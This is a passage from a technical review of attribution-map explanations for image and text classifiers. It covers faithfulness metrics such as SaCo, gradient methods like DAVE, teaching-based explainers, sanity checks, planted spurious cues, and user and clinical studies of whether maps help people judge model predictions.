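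In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) moved further away from removing pixels in order. Their salience-guided coefficient, SaCo, sorts the pixels by score, divides them into ten equal groups and hides each group separately. It then compares every pair of groups. The difference between their scores counts as positive if the group with the higher score causes at least as large a drop in probability, and as negative otherwise. The total is divided by the sum of the absolute differences to give a value between −1 and 1.

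In the cat photograph, hiding only the ear lowers the probability by 0.6, hiding only the whisker by 0.4 and hiding only the grass by 0. Consider two maps that wrongly rank the whisker above the ear:

| Map | Whisker | Ear | Grass | Calculation | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mistake | 10 | 9 | 0 | (−1 + 10 + 9) / 20 | 0.9 |
| Large mistake | 10 | 1 | 0 | (−9 + 10 + 1) / 20 | 0.1 |

Deletion and insertion cannot distinguish these maps. SaCo penalizes the second much more because its wrongly ordered scores are further apart. But it gives a perfect 1 to every map with the correct order, so it does not measure whether the scores are proportional to the effects.

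Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on vision transformers. SaCo's rankings had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of four removal tests, while the removal tests had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. Random maps scored close to zero on SaCo, as they should, but did as well as or better than established methods on some removal tests.

None of the ten methods was a trained explainer, so the results do not show how AHA or Ra-NEM would do. Both could get poor SaCo values even if their rankings were good. Møller and colleagues state that Ra-NEM's scores indicate only an order, but SaCo would treat the arbitrary gaps between them as differences in importance. Converting the scores to ranks first would be fairer but would lose much of what SaCo adds.

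SaCo fills hidden pixels with the image's average colour, so the fill-in problem remains. The number of groups also affects the score. The best method scored 0.604 with five groups and 0.365 with twenty. If the ear and the whisker are each enough for "cat", hiding only one changes nothing, so SaCo cannot give a map a higher score for finding them, whereas deletion eventually hides both.

When two such tests disagree, their results alone do not show which test is faulty. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) found a similar disagreement between deletion rankings and another property that a map should have, and concluded that only independent ground truth could show that the deletion test had failed. Planted shortcuts such as the white circle provide some ground truth, because the researcher knows what the model has learned to use. Counting how often AHA and Ra-NEM find such shortcuts would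 be more informative than another lead of a few hundredths in insertion score.

### DAVE: no explainer to train

DAVE, which Wróbel and colleagues introduced in February 2026, calculates its maps from the target model's gradients, so it doesn't train on any score. It treats each layer as the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. For example, if a layer computes x × x, one x is the factor and the other is the input. At x = 3, the gradient is 6, of which 3 comes from changing the input while the factor stays fixed and 3 comes from the change in the factor.

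DAVE keeps only the first half. Multiplying it by the input gives 3 × 3 = 9, which matches the output, while the full gradient would give 18. *LibraGrad* had also treated some factors as constants for this reason. To remove grid-like artefacts, DAVE also rotates the image slightly, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates the map back. Averaging 50 such maps preserves patterns that move with the object and weakens those tied to the patch grid.

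Wróbel and colleagues mainly tested whether the maps located objects, which concerns plausibility more than faithfulness. In one test on DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT, DAVE reached 65.8%, compared with 53.8% for the best competitor. Its lead was much smaller on the standard ViT-B/16, at 60.2% compared with 58.4%. On that model, DAVE was slightly behind on the share of attribution inside boxes drawn by people, with 78.6% compared with 80.8%.

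DAVE's faithfulness test removed the lowest-scored pixels first, and the class probability fell more slowly with DAVE than with the other methods. This shows that the pixels DAVE ranks low are often unnecessary. It doesn't test whether the highest-ranked pixels matter most to the prediction, and the paper doesn't compare DAVE with AHA. But DAVE doesn't optimize this curve, so its good result is stronger evidence than the same result from a method trained on it.

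DAVE also needs no retraining when the target model changes, but every map takes 50 forward and backward passes, or about 150 forward passes. By the same estimate, training AHA takes as much computation as producing 800,000 DAVE maps, while training Ra-NEM takes only as much as producing 12,000. DAVE therefore takes less computation for checking a new model on a few thousand images, while a trained explainer makes more sense when the model stays unchanged and maps are needed continuously.

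The part of the gradient that DAVE discards can matter to the prediction. In an attention layer, a patch can pass on its own content or change how much attention other patches receive. DAVE holds the attention weights fixed, so a patch that acts mainly by redirecting attention gets little credit. The averaging recovers at most some of this effect. A patch like the coloured one that decided which animal counted could therefore be nearly invisible in DAVE's map, even though hiding it would change the prediction.

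## 2018–2026: Whether maps help people understand and check decisions

The deletion and insertion tests that AHA and Ra-NEM train on involve no users. Someone with an attribution map may want to predict what the target model will do with other inputs, notice when it relies on the wrong evidence, or decide whether to trust a particular prediction. A map that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another.

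There is little evidence on whether maps from trained explainers help people understand and check decisions, and most of it is indirect. Nearly all studies with participants used maps computed from gradients, attention or masking. One trained explainer was designed to help a learner predict the target model's outputs, but the learner was another neural network, and the people in the study only ranked the explainer's maps.

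### Explanations trained to teach

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, treat an explanation as a teaching aid. Their method, SMaT, uses a student model that learns to copy the target model's predictions from a limited number of examples. The student also produces an attribution map of its own, which it learns to match to the explainer's map. Its loss for an input x is

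L_student = L_sim(S(x), T(x)) + β · L_expl(student's map, explainer's map),

where S(x) and T(x) are the predictions of the student and the target model. L_sim measures how far apart the predictions are, L_expl does the same for the maps, and β sets the weight of the maps.

A second level of training adjusts the explainer while the target model stays frozen. The loss is L_sim, computed on other examples after the student has learned from the maps. If giving one attention head more weight in the maps makes the updated student copy the target better, training increases that weight. Training a new student to completion for every adjustment would take too long, so SMaT keeps the same student throughout and estimates each adjustment's effect from a single student update.

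The student does not see maps when it predicts the target's output on new examples, so a map that merely encodes the predicted class, the leakage found in L2X, does not help it. Fernandes and colleagues mention an earlier explainer whose student did see the maps at that point. That explainer sometimes learned to encode the label by selecting only punctuation marks.

Like AT2, SMaT's explainer learns only one coefficient per attention head, 48 in total for the film review classifier. It averages the raw attention scores that each token receives in each head, sums these averages across heads, weighted by the coefficients, and applies a softmax. A constraint sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero.

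Fernandes and colleagues tested SMaT on three transformers: a film review classifier, a vision transformer for CIFAR-100 photographs, and a model that estimated translation quality. The first four rows of the table show how often the student's prediction matched the target's on new examples. The last two rows show the correlation between the student's and the target's quality scores. "Best fixed method" is the best of five gradient and attention methods without trained coefficients.

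| Task and number of student examples | No maps | Best fixed method | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Translation quality, 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Translation quality, 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

The gain is large for film reviews with few examples and small for photographs, where a plain average of all attention heads does almost as well. The comparison also favours attention maps, because the student's own map always comes from its attention weights. The student can copy an attention map directly, but to match a gradient map it must use its attention weights to approximate a different kind of quantity. This may be why gradient maps often made the student worse. People cannot copy attention weights,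 so a map that teaches a transformer well may not teach a person anything.

In SMaT's human evaluation, three volunteers looked at photographs with four maps each and ranked the maps by how closely they matched the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision. SMaT's maps ranked first by a clear margin. On film reviews, its maps also agreed better with words that people had marked, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.68 for the average of all heads. Both results measure plausibility, as did ExpNet's agreement with rationales, and the evaluation did not test whether the maps helped volunteers predict the classifier's decisions better.

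### Learning to predict a classifier from its maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran that check with people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, though none of their six kinds of map came from a trained explainer. They recruited 1,150 participants online. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice with further images. Some participants saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a map could not directly reveal the answer.

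The study covered three tasks, each with usable data from about 240 participants. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Another separated two families of leaves that look alike to non-experts. The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's output in the last session.

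| Maps shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control map, made from the image alone | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Sliding a patch over the image | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| *SmoothGrad* | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 percentage points on huskies and wolves is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that maps can help people understand a classifier. Over all three sessions of this task, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, *SmoothGrad* or the sliding patch than with no map. The gains for leaves were smaller, and no method helped with foxes.

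Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions the classifier uses but not which features of those regions matter. If it uses the ears of both species, the user can't tell from a highlighted ear whether the shape, the size or the colour matters. In support of this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The same limit applies to maps from trained explainers, however accurate they are.

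The control map highlights whatever stands out in the photograph and does not depend on the classifier. It did not help participants discover that the classifier used the background. The control is particularly relevant to explainers that receive only the image, because an explainer that always marked the animal, whatever the target model used, would be much like it.

Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to participants, and if anything slightly less so. Six methods and three tasks are too few to establish that faithful maps generally help less. But the result does mean that AHA's and Ra-NEM's good scores cannot replace a study with users.

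### Whether the map changes with the model

A map can expose a model's reliance on the wrong evidence only if the map depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first, a version of which Ra-NEM later passed, replaces the model's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the last layer, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the model trained on the correct labels.

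Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients fell in between. After randomization, its signed scores were almost uncorrelated with the original ones, but their absolute values still traced the outline of a bird. A viewer could easily have mistaken the picture for an explanation of the trained model.

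Adebayo and colleagues did not test trained explainers. An explainer that receives only the image, like AHA's, would fail their randomization test unless someone retrained it. If it were retrained on the randomized model, its map would almost certainly change, because that model gives it no useful signal. But this change would show only that the explainer needed some working model to learn from. It could still highlight the main object for every working model.

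In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) applied the shuffled-label test to trained mask networks, which take the classifier's internal features as input. The maps changed clearly, so the networks passed. However, passing is not enough to show that a map explains a specific classifier. Mask networks trained against a changing pool of classifiers, the approach of Żołna, Geras and Cho, located objects with an error of 33.4%, compared with 35.7% for those trained for one fixed classifier. Yet Phang and colleagues warn that maps from networks trained against a pool may be inadequate for interpreting one specific classifier.

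*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) ran the random-weights test on its own masks, which do not come from a trained explainer. Over 100 ImageNet photographs, the masks for the trained and random models had a correlation of 0.278, and the selected regions overlapped by about 4%. The remaining correlation presumably comes from the photographs, since a random model has learned nothing.

Two critiques weaken the evidence that passing or failing the test provides. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), a method can do well just because its maps contain random noise, which differs each time. Randomizing the network from the top down also leaves some of its activity nearly unchanged, so a faithful map without noise should stay somewhat similar to the map from before randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends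 on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label.

That two-object design would be a better test of trained explainers than random weights are. In one version, every image contains a digit and a shape, and one model learns to name the digit while another learns to name the shape. Both models work and receive the same images. Without retraining, an explainer that sees only the image would give both models the same map, which must be misleading for at least one of them.

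### Planted cues

Researchers can also plant a misleading cue in the training data so that they know what the model has learned to use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and required the figure to be below 10% for a normal model.

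They then compared the maps from both kinds of model with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the similarity on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. All four methods use gradients rather than a trained explainer.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores it | Dog breeds, model relies on the tag | Dog breeds, model ignores it |
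|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *SmoothGrad* | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But on the dog photographs, they highlighted it about as strongly when the model ignored it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model was using it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods. No map can highlight the tag if none of the images a user inspects contains it.

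The same paper describes a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model themselves. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for classifiers with a planted cue was 4. With *SmoothGrad* maps it was 3, whether or not participants knew that such cues might be present. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, knew about the possible cues and saw scores for named concepts, such as the tag, instead of maps.

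*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view, arguing that some explanations may reveal cues the user does not know about. It evaluates explanations by how well they separate models with a cue from models without one. This is a reasonable measure of the information they contain, but a person with a single model and no normal one to compare it with may still miss a difference that a statistical comparison can detect.

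*Feature salience* (February 2026) casts doubt even on the successes. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, the training images had no watermark. The networks trained under the first condition clearly used the watermark, because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class.

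The maps hardly reflected this. Under all three conditions, five gradient and relevance propagation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was visible. The watermark's presence in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance, compared with 2% to 3% for whether it had been informative or merely common in training. Clark and colleagues also retrained the networks with the colour encoding reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The images looked the same and the networks did equally well, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it.

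This is strong evidence that those methods follow conspicuous features, but Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which discard signs, and the 2018 tests had shown that much of the difference between a trained and a random model's maps lies in the signs. A watermark can also affect a prediction without being informative, because a network that has never seen one may react to it as an unfamiliar object. A faithful map should then mark the watermark. The study did not cover transformers or trained explainers.

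An explainer trained on masked images has some protection against this kind of false alarm. Hiding the watermark changes the output only if the target model responds to it, so highlighting it just because it stands out doesn't help the explainer in training. This protection depends on the training data, however. If only one image in a thousand has the watermark, it has little effect on the loss, and the explainer may instead highlight what usually matters, such as the animal. An explainer that takes only the image as input can also miss a cue that the classifier learned later, as AHA's first map missed the white circle.

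Clark and colleagues' three conditions would be a good test of both problems. Researchers could train an explainer for each classifier, check whether only the first explainer gives the watermark a high score, and apply each explainer to the other two classifiers.

### Deciding when to trust a prediction

Papers on attribution maps mention doctors more often than any other users. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), Wollek, Graf and colleagues asked three radiologists, two of them still in training, to look for air around the lung in 160 chest X-rays. The target model was a vision transformer. The maps came from Grad-CAM or from a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that combines attention with gradients. Neither method requires training an explainer.

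The radiologists first saw the X-ray with the model's prediction, then the same X-ray with a map. They found 211 of 330 cases (64%) before seeing the map and 216 (65%) afterwards. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they classified correctly, stayed at 84%. The five additional cases could easily be due to chance or to a second look at the same image. Wollek and colleagues treat the study as exploratory and make no claims of significance.

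The radiologists rated 47% of the attention-based maps useful, compared with 39% of the Grad-CAM maps. The gap was far wider on perturbation tests. When the most important patches were removed first, the attention-based maps scored 0.04 and Grad-CAM 0.12 (lower is better) on the same collection of X-rays. Even when maps were drawn from the true outline of the condition, the radiologists rated them useful in only 63% of the cases the model had correctly detected. Better explainers may therefore have limited room to help with this task.

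The maps were more valuable for checking the model. On some X-rays, both kinds of map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube recognizes patients who already have a diagnosis and may miss those who don't. The radiologists said afterwards that the maps had helped them see this weakness. Since maps can also highlight a cue that the model ignores, removing the tube from the images and running the model again would help confirm the finding.

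Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, ran a much larger study with 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. The classifier was convolutional, and the maps again did not come from a trained explainer. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

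Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both, evidently because the written explanations persuaded them to accept mistakes.

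Maps also caused harm when their quality did not match that of the advice. Accuracy was 4.9 points lower than without an explanation when correct advice came with a poor map, or wrong advice came with a medically sensible one. When the quality of the map and the advice matched, maps and text together were most useful, 4.5 points better than maps alone and 7.1 points better than text alone.

A faithful map can lead a doctor to a worse decision. Suppose a classifier wrongly diagnoses pneumonia because of a harmless shadow in the lung. A faithful map marks the shadow, which is where a doctor would expect pneumonia, and so makes the mistake more convincing. If the classifier is right for an odd reason, a faithful map marks something irrelevant. The doctor learns something true about the classifier but may reject a correct diagnosis, leaving the patient worse off.

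Participants' preferences were a poor guide to usefulness. They liked written explanations best and maps least, slightly less than no explanation. They thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made all the predictions. Each decision took 36 seconds without an explanation and about four seconds longer with maps.

An explanation can also raise people's accuracy without making them better at recognizing mistakes. If it makes them 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, and the advice is right 70% of the time, their accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, therefore lists separate measures for over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). It also shows that the field depends heavily on paid online participants,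 listing sixteen studies that used them and one with actual users.

Two experiments from 2026 had results similar to those of Kayser and colleagues. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual logic puzzles first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with an explanation, which was either written or a map made by hiding parts of the puzzle. Accuracy rose when participants saw the answer but not when they saw the explanation, while confidence rose only with the explanation. The sample is small, but showing the answer before the explanation separates their effects, which most studies cannot do.

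*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested only written explanations. Participants followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so their accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the clinical study, maps seem less persuasive than text, which may be an advantage when the model is wrong.
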